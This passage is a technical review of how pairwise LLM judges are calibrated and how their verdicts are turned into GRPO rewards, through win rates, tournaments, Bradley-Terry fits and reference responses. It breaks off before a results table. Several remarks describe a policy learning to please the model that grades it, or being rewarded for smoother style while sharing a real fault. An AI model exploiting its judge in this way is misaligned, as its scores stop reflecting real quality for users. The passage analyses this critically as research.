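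In a second method by Tamber and colleagues, the judge's prompt includes what human raters wrote about two earlier responses to the same request. In a small test, four judges classified whether each of 60 responses leaked private information. Their average agreement with the researchers' labels (kappa) rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when the prompt included the ratings of the other response to the same request. The method may make judgments more accurate, but it requires human ratings for every request and does not calibrate the judge's probabilities.

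The available tests that compare models with several human raters per pair are less direct. On MultiPref, the Skywork model was overconfident about pairs that most raters called ties, but it is a scalar model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's probabilities were further from the human votes when it wrote an explanation before giving its verdict. A reliability table for a modern reasoning comparator on pairs with many human votes would be much more informative than either result.

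### Correcting judges with a small human sample

A correction fitted on one policy's responses may not suit another policy. Landesberg and Narayan address this with a simple check. They fit a curve $f$ from a judge's scores to reference labels on a small sample, then label a few responses from each new policy and test whether the average error is still zero:

$$E[\,Y - f(S)\,] = 0,$$

where $S$ is the judge's score and $Y$ is the label. The curve passed for a copy of the original policy, a larger model and a model with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful model, whose responses were 0.31 worse on a scale from 0 to 1 than the corrected scores implied. Without any correction, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average quality in none of 50 repetitions.

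The labels came from GPT-5, and the judges scored one response at a time, but the check matters even more for a comparator used to train a policy, because the policy keeps changing. The check needs one adjustment for pairs, because if the responses come in random order, overconfidence in response 1 and overconfidence in response 2 cancel out, and the average error is zero even for a bad comparator. A developer should compare the comparator's confidence in its own choice with how often people agree with that choice. About 100 new human votes would reveal a gap of 10 percentage points.

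Several judges together can offer more to correct than one. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 language models on pairs from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, and combined them with small samples of human votes. The method gives each judge $k$ its own scores $s$ for the models under comparison and its own order bias $b_k$:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_{ki} - s_{kj} \pm b_k.$$

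The sign is positive when $i$ comes first and negative when it comes second. After removing each judge's order bias, the method in its simplest form extracts the scores that the judges have in common. It then applies temperature scaling, multiplying these scores by one constant that it fits to the human votes.

Fitting one constant takes far fewer votes than scoring every model from human votes alone. With 20 models and 200 human votes, estimation error would raise expected log loss by about 0.048 if the scores came only from human votes, and by about 0.003 if they came from the scaled consensus. The consensus adds further loss if people rank the models differently from the judges, and collecting more votes does not reduce it. In this example, the consensus is better if this extra loss is below 0.045. Cai and colleagues therefore also offer a version that relies less on the judges when the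 human votes contradict them.

On Chatbot Arena, the method ranked the 20 models well even when there were too few human votes to fit scores from the votes alone. Below 800 votes, that fit sometimes failed, which can happen when a model has won or lost all its comparisons and its best-fitting score is therefore infinite. The results are rankings and log losses on held-out human votes, so they are more relevant to preferences than most work on calibration. But the method estimates how often people prefer one model to another, not which of two particular responses they would choose, so it suits evaluation better than training.

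Developers who assemble a panel often keep only the most accurate judges. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that this wastes information. If judges make independent errors and judge $k$ is right with probability $a_k$, the best weight for its vote is

$$w_k = \ln\frac{a_k}{1 - a_k}.$$

A judge that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85. The second judge is just as informative, because the panel can reverse that judge's vote. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time adds no information.

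Real judges make many of the same errors, so adding their weights as if the judges were independent produces extreme probabilities. On JudgeBench, where the labels depend on which answer is correct, this weighting raised accuracy to 73.9%, from 70.4% for a simple majority vote, but more than doubled log loss, from 0.57 to 1.23. The panel's combined probability therefore needs its own correction, even when each judge's accuracy is known precisely.

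Li reports that with such a correction the full panel beats a panel of only the best judges, but the log losses are hard to believe. Each wrong verdict has a log loss of at least 0.69, so the corrected average of 0.016 on JudgeBench would allow errors on only about 2% of pairs, while the uncorrected panels were wrong on 20% to 30%. The argument for keeping weak judges is sound in theory, but these figures are not good evidence of how much they help in practice.

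Without any human labels, a developer can still estimate which judges are more reliable than others. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, give each judge its own temperature $\tau_k$ in a Bradley-Terry model, so that

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\tau_k}\right).$$

If two responses differ by 2 points, a judge with a temperature of 1 should give the better one a probability of 0.88, and a judge with a temperature of 4 should give it 0.62. The method fits all scores and temperatures together. Judges whose verdicts contradict the common ranking, or form cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, get higher temperatures and have less influence on the scores.

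This method produces better rankings than a plain average, according to Qian and colleagues, but it cannot make the panel match human vote shares. Doubling all the scores and all the temperatures leaves every predicted probability the same, so we can learn from the data only how the judges compare with one another. We need human votes to detect overconfidence that all the judges share.

### Where calibration matters

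Calibration matters most when the probabilities are used directly as rewards. Suppose a policy samples four responses, and a comparator gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 of beating the same reference response. Under GRPO the advantages are 0.93, 0.64, 0.07 and −1.65. After temperature scaling with the $T$ of 2.7 from the earlier example, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.69, 0.63 and 0.50, and the advantages are 1.15, 0.55, −0.17 and −1.53. The order is the same, but training now slightly discourages the third response instead of slightly encouraging it, and separates the best two more. If the rewards were log-odds, temperature scaling would change nothing, because GRPO cancels any constant factor.

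Calibration also matters when a developer decides which pairs to send to people. A rule might accept the comparator's verdict when its confidence is above 0.9, on the assumption that people would disagree with at most 10% of those verdicts. If the comparator is overconfident, people might disagree with 25% of the verdicts it gives at a confidence of 0.95. If the developer instead sends a fixed share of pairs to people, such as the least certain 25%, only the order of the confidences matters, and temperature scaling does not change that order.

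The value of a label depends on both the chance of an error and how serious the error would be, so low confidence is not always a good reason to ask for one. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 scoring four responses per request, where a better label was available for a quarter of the requests. Choosing those requests by the gap between the top two scores achieved only 5% of the possible improvement over random choice, because the top scores were nearly always tied. Asking GPT-5 for a 95% interval around each score and choosing the requests with the widest intervals achieved 26%. The intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time, so they were badly calibrated but still useful for choosing which requests to label.

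A comparator's probability near 0.5 can mean that people are split or that the comparator is uncertain how they would vote. One more human vote helps a lot in the second case but little in the first. Li and colleagues point out that their training method targets disagreement between people, and that expressing the comparator's uncertainty would require a distribution over possible vote shares. Repeated samples might roughly distinguish the two cases. Ten traces that all give 0.5 suggest that people are split, while five that give 0.9 and five that give 0.1 suggest that the comparator is uncertain.

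Calibration matters less when only the winner counts, as in a best-of-n tournament, because temperature scaling cannot change who wins a match. It can still change a ranking based on summed win probabilities. Suppose A beats B and C with a probability of 0.70 each, and B beats C with a probability of 0.999. A has the highest total, 1.40 against 1.30 for B. Dividing all the log-odds by 2.7 puts B ahead, 1.35 to 1.16. This can happen only because no single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three probabilities. Qian and colleagues show that when one set does fit, temperature scaling only shrinks the distances between the scores, so the ranking stays the same.

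## Turning comparisons within a group into rewards

A comparator's verdicts concern pairs, but GRPO needs one reward for each response in the group. The most direct conversion is to compare every response with every other one and use its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij},$$

where $n$ is the size of the group and $p_{ij}$ is 1 if response $i$ beats response $j$, 0 if it loses and 0.5 for a tie. A preference probability can take the place of the verdict. The win rate estimates how often a response would beat another response that the current policy might have given to the same request.

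### The win rate over all pairs

A group of $n$ responses contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Comparing every pair once takes 6 calls to the comparator for 4 responses, 28 for 8 and 120 for 16. Comparing each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on 128 requests per step, with 16 responses to each. Comparing every pair within each group would take 15,360 calls per step, or 30,720 in both orders, to a comparator with 235 billion parameters.

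The rest of this section uses the example of a policy that writes four letters of condolence, a, b, c and d. The comparator prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, perhaps because a different criterion decides each pair. All three beat d, which gets the name of the deceased wrong.

| Letter | Against a | Against b | Against c | Against d | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | win | loss | win | 2/3 |
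| b | loss | – | win | win | 2/3 |
| c | win | loss | – | win | 2/3 |
| d | loss | loss | loss | – | 0 |

GRPO turns these win rates into advantages of about 0.58 for a, b and c, and −1.73 for d. Training therefore discourages d and treats the other three alike, which seems right, since the verdicts give no reason to favour any one of them over the others.

Counting wins is also the usual way to rank competitors in sport. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), a review of the statistics, calls it a strong norm for balanced tournaments. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model that judges its own responses. The model wrote four responses to each request and judged every pair four times, twice in each order, giving 24 verdicts per request. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model is the judge, rose from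 52.4% to 59.9%. Ou and colleagues say that counting wins resolves cycles, but in the example it does so only by producing a three-way tie.

Win rates carry little information about how much better one response is than another. If the four letters had a clear order, their win rates would be 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however much the letters differed in quality. Preference probabilities do not necessarily help, because GRPO would produce the same advantages even if the better letter had only a 55% chance of winning each pair.

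### Cycles and the Kemeny rule

A cycle does more damage when the developer saves calls by skipping some pairs. One way to do this is to arrange the letters in a circle and compare only neighbours, which takes four calls instead of six. Three different circles are possible, and each puts a different letter on top:

| Order of the circle | Win rate of a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
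| a, c, b, d | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| a, b, d, c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The winner gets an advantage of 1.41, the two letters in the middle get 0 and d gets −1.41. In the first circle, a wins because it never meets c. If the order is random, a, b and c do equally well on average, because each again has a mean of 2/3 over the three circles. But a single training step uses only one circle, so it pushes the policy towards one letter even though the full set of verdicts does not support that preference.

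Repeated votes can show which verdict in a cycle is least reliable. Suppose the comparator judges each pair eight times, and a beats b by 7–1, b beats c by 6–2, and c beats a by 5–3. If every vote were a fair coin toss, a split of 5–3 or wider would occur 73% of the time, but a split of 7–1 or wider only 7% of the time, so the verdict for c over a could easily be chance.

The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. The ranking a, b, c contradicts 8 votes: 1 on the first pair, 2 on the second and 5 on the third. The ranking c, a, b contradicts 10, and the other four contradict at least 12. So the rule chooses a, b, c, with d last. In a three-way cycle like this one, this is equivalent to dropping the weakest verdict.

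When many cycles overlap, the rule may not identify a single weakest verdict to drop. Checking every ranking soon becomes impractical as the group grows, because four responses have 24 possible rankings and 16 have about 21 trillion. The rule also produces only a ranking, so the developer still has to decide how far apart the rewards should be.

Averaging the vote shares is simpler and needs no search. If d loses every vote, the averages are 0.75 for a, 0.625 for both b and c, and 0 for d, which gives advantages of 0.85, 0.43, 0.43 and −1.71. Averaging also ranks a first, and it keeps some information about the margins. It does not separate b from c, which the Kemeny rule does because b won their direct comparison, but this seems a minor loss for training. The larger drawback is the number of calls, since eight votes on each of six pairs take 48.

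### NVIDIA's circle

NVIDIA used the circle to train Nemotron 3 Nano. It compared each of the 16 responses with the next one, and the last with the first, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair. Each response appears once in first position and once in second. If the comparator always gave an extra half point to the response in first position, every response's average would rise by a quarter of a point, and GRPO would cancel the increase. Order bias that varies from pair to pair does not cancel in this way.

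The reward is based on the comparator's helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, not on wins. If the scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ are equal, the six-point ranking $s_r$, where a low number favours the first response, separates them:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5).$$

Each response's reward is then the average of its scores from its two matches, before an adjustment for length. With invented scores for the four letters, the calculation looks like this:

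| Match | Helpfulness scores | Ranking | Scores used |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 and 3 | 2 | 4 and 3 |
| b, c | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3.5 and 2.5 |
| c, d | 3 and 1 | 2 | 3 and 1 |
| d, a | 1 and 4 | 5 | 1 and 4 |

Letter a averages 4, b averages (3 + 3.5)/2 = 3.25, c averages (2.5 + 3)/2 = 2.75 and d averages 1. Their advantages are 1.13, 0.45, 0 and −1.59.

The tie-breaker can push a pair that the comparator scored equally further apart than a pair it scored differently. Scores of 3 and 3 with a ranking of 2 become 4.5 and 1.5, a difference of 3 points, while scores of 4 and 3 with the same ranking stay as they are, a difference of 1 point. A ranking of 1 would push the tied scores to 5.5 and 0.5, which are off the scale. This matters little if the comparator gives equal scores only when its ranking is close to the middle, as its training encourages.

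A more serious problem is that each response faces only two opponents. Suppose 16 responses have a clear order of quality, they are placed around the circle at random, and the comparator never makes a mistake. A response picked at random still has a one in three chance of being better than both its neighbours, so on average more than five of the 16 would win both their matches. The eighth-best response would do so 27% of the time. Using scores instead of wins reduces this effect, because a mediocre response between two bad ones may still get only a 3, but the scores also shift with the opponent.

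NVIDIA's researchers later replaced the circle with comparisons between all pairs of the 16 responses, in order to get a high-quality training signal. They did this for Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model built on the same pretrained base (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*). They kept the same kind of comparator and combined the scores in the same way, so each reward averages 15 comparisons instead of two. This would make random error about 2.7 times smaller if the errors were independent. Over about 30 training steps of 128 requests each, comparing all pairs takes roughly 460,000 comparisons, against 61,000 for the circle.

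The new model scored 83.5% on Arena Hard v2, which a language model grades, against 67.7% for Nemotron 3 Nano. However, the two models also differ in most other parts of their training, and the researchers report no test of the circle against all pairs. How much the change helped is therefore unknown, although it shows which comparisons they thought were worth the compute.

### One group member as a temporary reference

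A developer can also compare one response from the group with all the others, which takes $n-1$ calls. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Writing-Zero* to train models for creative writing in Chinese. For each request, they picked a random response from the group as a temporary reference. Their comparator scored both responses in a pair from 0 to 10, and a response earned +1 if it outscored the reference and −1 otherwise. They used these rewards directly as advantages, without GRPO's normalisation. They reasoned that the average should be zero anyway, because a random response beats another random response half the time.

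The choice of reference determines what the policy can learn from a group. In the example with four letters, choosing a as the reference gives c a reward of +1 and b and d rewards of −1. Letter b is much better than d, but both lost to a, so training treats them alike. Choosing d as the reference gives a, b and c +1 each, so the policy can't learn which of them is best.

Jia and colleagues dealt with very good and very bad references by discarding groups in which most rewards had the same sign (at least 13 in a group of 16 responses). This wastes many responses the policy has already generated. Even with a perfect comparator and no ties, a random reference would be among the best four or worst three responses in 7 of 16 groups, and the rule would discard all of those groups.

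The approach worked better than a scalar reward model in their experiments. They trained Qwen3-32B-Base, which had no previous instruction training, once with the comparator and once with a scalar model and ordinary GRPO. A separate scorer, trained on human annotations, rated the results 3.84 with the comparator and 2.83 with the scalar model, up from 1.23 before training. The policy trained on the scalar model had partly collapsed into gibberish, yet it scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark with automatic grading (8.87 against 8.29).

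The human evaluation is less decisive. Jia and colleagues trained a second pair of policies from a model that already followed instructions, and people compared the two policies' responses to 166 requests. People preferred the comparator's policy 28 times and the scalar model's policy 18 times, and saw no difference in the other 120. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five. People clearly preferred the comparator's policy to the model it started from, by 47 to 13. The policies in these tests differed in both reward model and training algorithm, so the results cannot show how much the temporary reference contributed.

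The comparator did this well even though it was the less accurate judge. On two in-house sets of writing preferences, it chose the preferred response 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the scalar model, which had far more training data. Taking a majority of eight votes raised the comparator's accuracy to 59.2% and 57.6%. Requiring a response to win two votes against the reference raised the trained policy's score only from 3.84 to 3.86.

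Order bias was a persistent problem in building this comparator. Jia and colleagues first collected example judgments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the higher score to the first response about 60% of the time. They kept only the pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, which left 500 of 1,000. After learning from these balanced examples, their comparator favoured the second response instead. Reinforcement learning then brought the share of comparisons won by the second response close to 50% on average, but that share still fluctuated between training batches.

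To reduce the swings, they weighted correct verdicts in the comparator's training by position. If the comparator picked the first response in 60% of a batch, correct verdicts for a first response were weighted by 0.8 and those for a second response by 1.2. This made the share of first-response picks visibly steadier. Opposite biases can still cancel out to an average of 50%, so confirming that the bias was gone would require measuring how often verdicts stay the same when the two responses are swapped.

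Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested a version with finer-grained rewards. They also chose a random group member, which they call a pivot, but compared it with every other response in both orders and used the average scores as rewards, so two responses that both beat the pivot can get different rewards. The pivot's own reward is its average score over all its comparisons.

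They also ran the most direct test of whether comparing all pairs is worth the extra computation. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, was both the policy and the judge, and it wrote eight responses to each request. The table shows win rates in percent, as graded by language models. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

| Reward | Judgments per request | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard, hard prompts | Arena Hard, creative writing |
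|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Each response scored alone | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pivot, both orders | 14 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All sets of three | 56 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs outperformed the pivot on every measure. The difference exceeded the margin of error of about 0.8 points on hard prompts but not in creative writing. The pivot was slightly better than separate scoring in all three columns, but the policy trained with it did no better on hard prompts than before training. A larger judge might need fewer comparisons to produce a usable reward, so these results may not apply to a comparator like NVIDIA's.

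In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare each response with the one the policy writes when it always takes the most likely next token, instead of with a random response. This reference is of fairly typical quality, which avoids the worst random picks. They found that comparing everything with one response still makes the others hard to tell apart, so they use the scores only to seed a knockout tournament. The strongest seed meets the weakest in the first round, so good responses are less likely to eliminate each other early.

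The seeding and the tournament take $n-1$ comparisons each, or 14 in total for eight responses, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. Responses that last more rounds rank higher, and average scores separate those eliminated in the same round. Zhang and colleagues report that this estimates advantages almost as accurately as comparing all pairs. They use the ranking from all pairs as the standard, so the test measures agreement with the same judge's full set of comparisons, not with human preferences.

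### Repeated tournaments

A tournament can also work without seeds if the developer runs it several times. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shuffles eight responses, pairs them off and gives each winner a point. The winners go on to the next round until one is left. Each tournament takes 7 comparisons and gives the champion 3 points, the other finalist 2, the two losing semi-finalists 1 each and the remaining four nothing. The method adds up the points over several tournaments and rescales them so that the response with the most points gets 1 and the one with the fewest gets 0.

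The four letters show why repetition matters. If a meets b and c meets d in the first round, c beats a in the final. Then b gets 0 points, the same as d, only because it met a early. Letter a wins one of the other two possible draws, and b wins the other. If each draw is used once, a, b and c each get 3 points and d gets none, the same tie that the full set of comparisons gives.

Yang and colleagues trained a small model to write research reports, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The table gives the trained model's scores on Deep Research Bench after one and two passes through the training data.

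| Reward | Calls per request | Training time (hours) | Score after first pass | Score after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 tournaments | 56 | – | 47.0 | 53.8 |

The researchers conclude that tournaments need fewer model calls than comparing all pairs and give better results. Up to three tournaments do need fewer calls, but the evidence for better results is weak. Three tournaments gave the best score after the first pass and the worst after the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the best number of repeats depends on the stage of training, but each figure comes from a single training run, so much of the variation may be chance. The same model also supplied the rewards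 and graded the final reports, so the scores partly measure how well the policy learned to write reports that this model scores highly.

Four tournaments beat a full set of comparisons that takes the same number of calls, even though the tournaments repeat some pairs and skip others. One possible reason is the spacing of the rewards. With eight responses in a clear order, win rates give the best one an advantage of 1.53. The points from one tournament give the champion 2.02 and each first-round loser −0.83, so training concentrates more on the top response. If this explains the result, a developer could get the same effect by changing how win rates map to rewards.

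Separate scoring also did better than the main comparison suggests. Yang and colleagues report averages for five such methods, with a score of 39.0 after the first pass and a training time of 11.5 hours. But one of them, which normalises the scores for each part of the rubric separately, reached 50.7 after the second pass, level with comparing all pairs.

### Fitting scores to an incomplete set of comparisons

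When responses meet different opponents, raw win rates are misleading, because beating a strong response should count for more than beating a weak one. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this by finding the scores that best fit all the verdicts together.

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to maths and coding problems. A program checks the answers, and its results are the rewards when a group contains both right and wrong responses. If all the responses are right or all are wrong, GRPO can't learn from those results, so a language model compares the solutions, looking at the reasoning as well as the answer.

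As soon as the policy finishes a solution, the judge compares it with the best, the median and the worst of those already finished. The best and the worst show roughly where the new solution ranks, and the median narrows it down. The judge sees each pair in only one order, chosen at random, and picks a winner or declares a tie. A group of 16 solutions needs about 42 comparisons this way, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

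Zhou and colleagues then fit a score $\beta_i$ to each solution by minimising

$$-\sum_{(i,j)} \big[\,o_{ij} \log \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j) + (1 - o_{ij}) \log \sigma(\beta_j - \beta_i)\,\big] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \beta_i^2.$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the outcome for solution $i$, which is 0.5 for a tie and up to 1 for a win. The sum counts each match twice, once from each side. The last term pulls the scores towards zero, which keeps them finite even for a solution that won all its matches. The final step rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.

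With a win counted as 1, the formula gives the four letters in the circle, a, b, c and d, scores of 0.92, 0.18, −0.18 and −0.92, which become rewards of 1, 0.60, 0.40 and 0. Letters b and c had the same raw win rate, one half. The fit puts b ahead because b beat c and lost to the strong letter a, while c's only win was against d.

This inference depends on preferences having no cycles. The fitted scores imply that a would beat c with a probability of 0.75, but the comparator prefers c. The fit fills in the missing comparison as if the judge were consistent. With all six verdicts, the fit would again give a, b and c equal scores, so it improves on win rates only when comparisons are missing.

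On competition maths and coding benchmarks scored on correctness, Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.6% over training on checked answers alone. Training was also 27% to 41% faster because fewer groups were wasted. The three-opponent scheme performed about as well as comparing all pairs. These results are good evidence that comparisons can make groups with identical rewards useful for training. They are weaker evidence for tasks such as writing letters of condolence, where no program supplies the reward in the other groups.

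Another way to choose opponents is a Swiss tournament, a format used in chess in which nobody is eliminated and each round pairs competitors with similar results so far. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes using this schedule to compare a coding agent's attempts at a task, then fitting a Bradley-Terry model in which some verdicts can count for more. For eight attempts, five rounds of four matches take 20 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, but with six or fewer attempts the schedule saves almost nothing.

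The table compares the number of calls when the comparator sees each pair in one order.

| Scheme | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 120 |
| Swiss rounds | 20 | 48 |
| Best, median and worst so far | 18 | 42 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 | 45 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 30 |
| Circle | 8 | 16 |
| One temporary reference | 7 | 15 |

For groups of eight, the schemes that keep most of the information save only a quarter to a third of the calls, so comparing all pairs is often sensible. For groups of 16, they save about 60%, and the savings keep growing with group size.

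### What relative rewards lose

Every reward in this section depends only on how a response compares with others in its group, so even a group of bad responses has winners. If all four letters get the deceased's name wrong, the least bad one can receive the same advantage of 1.34 as the best of four excellent letters. The weakest of the four excellent letters gets −1.34, so training makes it less likely.

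GRPO is partly responsible, because it subtracts the group's average from any kind of reward. But a judge that scored each letter separately might give all four the lowest mark, and the advantages would then be zero. Win rates without ties cannot all be equal when the group has an even number of responses. Four letters share six wins, so some letters get nonzero advantages even if the comparator is effectively picking winners at random.

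Rewarding the least bad response can help a policy that cannot yet write a good letter. In *Reasoning Arena*, comparisons provided a training signal even in groups with only wrong answers, which are most common early in training. Rewarding the least bad response becomes harmful when all the responses share the same important fault and differ only in unimportant ways. The comparator then rewards whichever letter has the smoother style, and the policy learns nothing about checking the name.

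Relative rewards also do not show whether training is working. The average win rate in a group is always one half, so the average reward stays flat whether the policy improves or gets worse. Yang and colleagues warn that tournament rewards cannot show when training has converged, and they used a separate benchmark to track progress.

NVIDIA's helpfulness scores keep some of the lost information about a group's overall quality, because the comparator can give both responses in a pair a 1. The tie-breaker then removes part of it by turning scores of 1 and 1 with a ranking of 3 into 1.5 and 0.5. A developer could check the original scores before applying the tie-breaker and skip the group if they are all low and equal. If the comparator outputs only a winner, the developer can judge the group's overall quality only by comparing its responses with one from outside the group.

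## Rewards from fixed reference responses and from scorers trained on pairs

For each request, the developer can choose one reference response from outside the group and have the comparator compare it with every response the policy samples. A group of 16 takes 16 comparisons, the same number as NVIDIA's circle, but no response can win just because it was compared with a weak neighbour.

Comparing responses with an outside reference also makes the average reward a measure of progress. Win rates within a group always average one half, but a policy that goes from winning 30% of its comparisons with the reference to winning 60% has improved, at least by the comparator's standard. If four letters of condolence all get the deceased's name wrong, they can also all lose to a reference that gets it right, so training favours none of them.

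### Probability or log-odds

Let $p_i$ be the comparator's probability that response $i$ beats the reference. The simplest reward is $p_i$ itself. The alternative is its log-odds, which under the Bradley-Terry model equal a difference between hidden scores:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = r_i - r_0,$$

where $r_0$ is the score of the reference. Every response in the group has the same $r_0$, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the mean. If the model holds, log-odds rewards therefore train the policy exactly as the hidden scores would. Probabilities squeeze the same scores together at the extremes. A response that goes from 0 to 1 point above the reference gains 0.23 in probability, while one that goes from 4 to 5 points above it gains only 0.01.

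In theory, then, log-odds are the better reward. In practice they depend most on the probabilities closest to 0 and 1, which are the hardest to get right. Suppose a group of four has these probabilities:

| Probability | Log-odds | Advantage from probability | Advantage from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.70 | −1.32 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.26 | −0.47 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.74 | 1.35 |

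If the comparator is overconfident, and raters would in fact prefer each of the last three responses to the reference 90% of the time, all three should get an advantage of 0.58. The probability reward still gives all three a positive advantage. The log-odds reward gives one of them a negative advantage and another a large positive one, even though raters would prefer both to the reference equally often.

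Overconfidence that temperature scaling could correct does no harm here, because GRPO cancels it. Errors that differ between responses do cause harm, and they are likely after a reasoning trace, when the probability mostly reflects how clearly the trace states its conclusion. Raising the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. A developer would need thousands of human votes to check whether the first increase reflects a real difference in human preference.

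It helps to treat every probability above 0.95 as 0.95, which caps the log-odds at about 2.9. Shares of repeated samples need a similar adjustment, since ten wins in ten samples would give infinite log-odds. Adding half a win and half a loss to each count gives log-odds of 3.0 for ten wins and 1.8 for nine. The training studies below all avoid extreme log-odds by using probabilities, wins or scores as rewards instead.

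### When the policy outgrows its reference

A single reference stops being useful once the policy always beats it. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a group in which every response wins has equal rewards, so all its advantages are zero. For groups of eight whose verdicts are independent, the share of groups without any signal grows quickly:

| Policy's win rate against the reference | Groups of eight with identical verdicts |
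|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

A reference that is too good causes the same problem, because a policy that wins 10% of the time also gets no signal from 43% of its groups. Using probabilities does not solve this, because GRPO would magnify the difference between 0.997 and 0.999.

Rewards based on correct answers become less useful in the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that as their policy improved at maths and science problems, more groups contained only correct solutions. Their method compares the solutions in such groups, and its lead over training on checked answers alone widened steadily during training.

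A reference separates two responses only if its quality lies between theirs. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 9, 7, 5 and 2, and the comparator makes no mistakes. The table shows how many references each response beats.

| Qualities of the references | Response of quality 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 6 and 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
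| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One well-chosen reference divides the group of responses in two. Three references spread over the range of quality in the policy's responses recover the full order, but three weak references, like a single strong one, don't separate the responses.

The same rule applies to evaluation. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports a test of 22 reference models on Arena Hard v2, where a judge compares every evaluated model with the same reference. The best and worst models made poor references because they nearly always won or nearly always lost. A poor choice greatly reduced the correlation with human rankings, and the choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The study ranks finished models, but the same problem arises in training on any request where the policy's responses nearly always beat the reference or nearly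 always lose to it.

One remedy is to replace a reference once the policy has beaten it. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave every writing request a list of references ordered from worst to best. The list included a response from the untrained policy, so that early wins were possible, and responses from four stronger models. The policy earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and after a win it was compared with the next reference on the list. With language models as graders, the average score over three writing benchmarks rose from 82.2 to 84.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 84.0 to 87.3 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

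A single win is weak evidence that the policy has become better than a reference. The judge agreed with people 75% of the time, so some moves up the list must have come from its mistakes, and the method never moves back down. Because the references change, the average reward can also stay flat while the policy steadily improves.

Lei and colleagues always showed the judge the policy's response second, to avoid a second call with the order reversed. They expected the judge to favour the first response and wanted this disadvantage to push the policy harder. A constant disadvantage only makes the reference slightly stronger, but any order bias that varies from pair to pair stays in the reward.

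### Counting wins against several anchors

The *RRC* study by Wang and colleagues is the most detailed test of how to turn a comparator's output into a reward. The researchers trained comparators and scalar reward models on the same 40,500 human preference labels from HelpSteer3, starting from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The comparators also learned from the raters' written explanations, which the scalar models did not see.

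The 3-billion-parameter comparator ranked responses much better than the scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, whose labels depend mostly on correctness. To see whether this lead would carry over to training, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama policy on 7,500 open-ended requests with GRPO, sampling eight responses per request. They built the reward from the comparator in three ways:

- **Probability.** The comparator compares each response with the one the current policy writes when it always takes the most likely next token. The reward is the probability of the verdict letter for the sampled response.
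- **Wins within the group.** The comparator compares all pairs, and the reward is the number of wins.
- **Wins against anchors.** A fixed model writes eight anchors for each request before training. The reward is the number of anchors a response beats.

For both kinds of win count, they also tried taking the majority of eight votes on each pair. Within the group, they combined the votes with an approximation of the Kemeny rule to remove cycles. The table gives results in percent for the 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers. WildBench scores run from 0 to 100.

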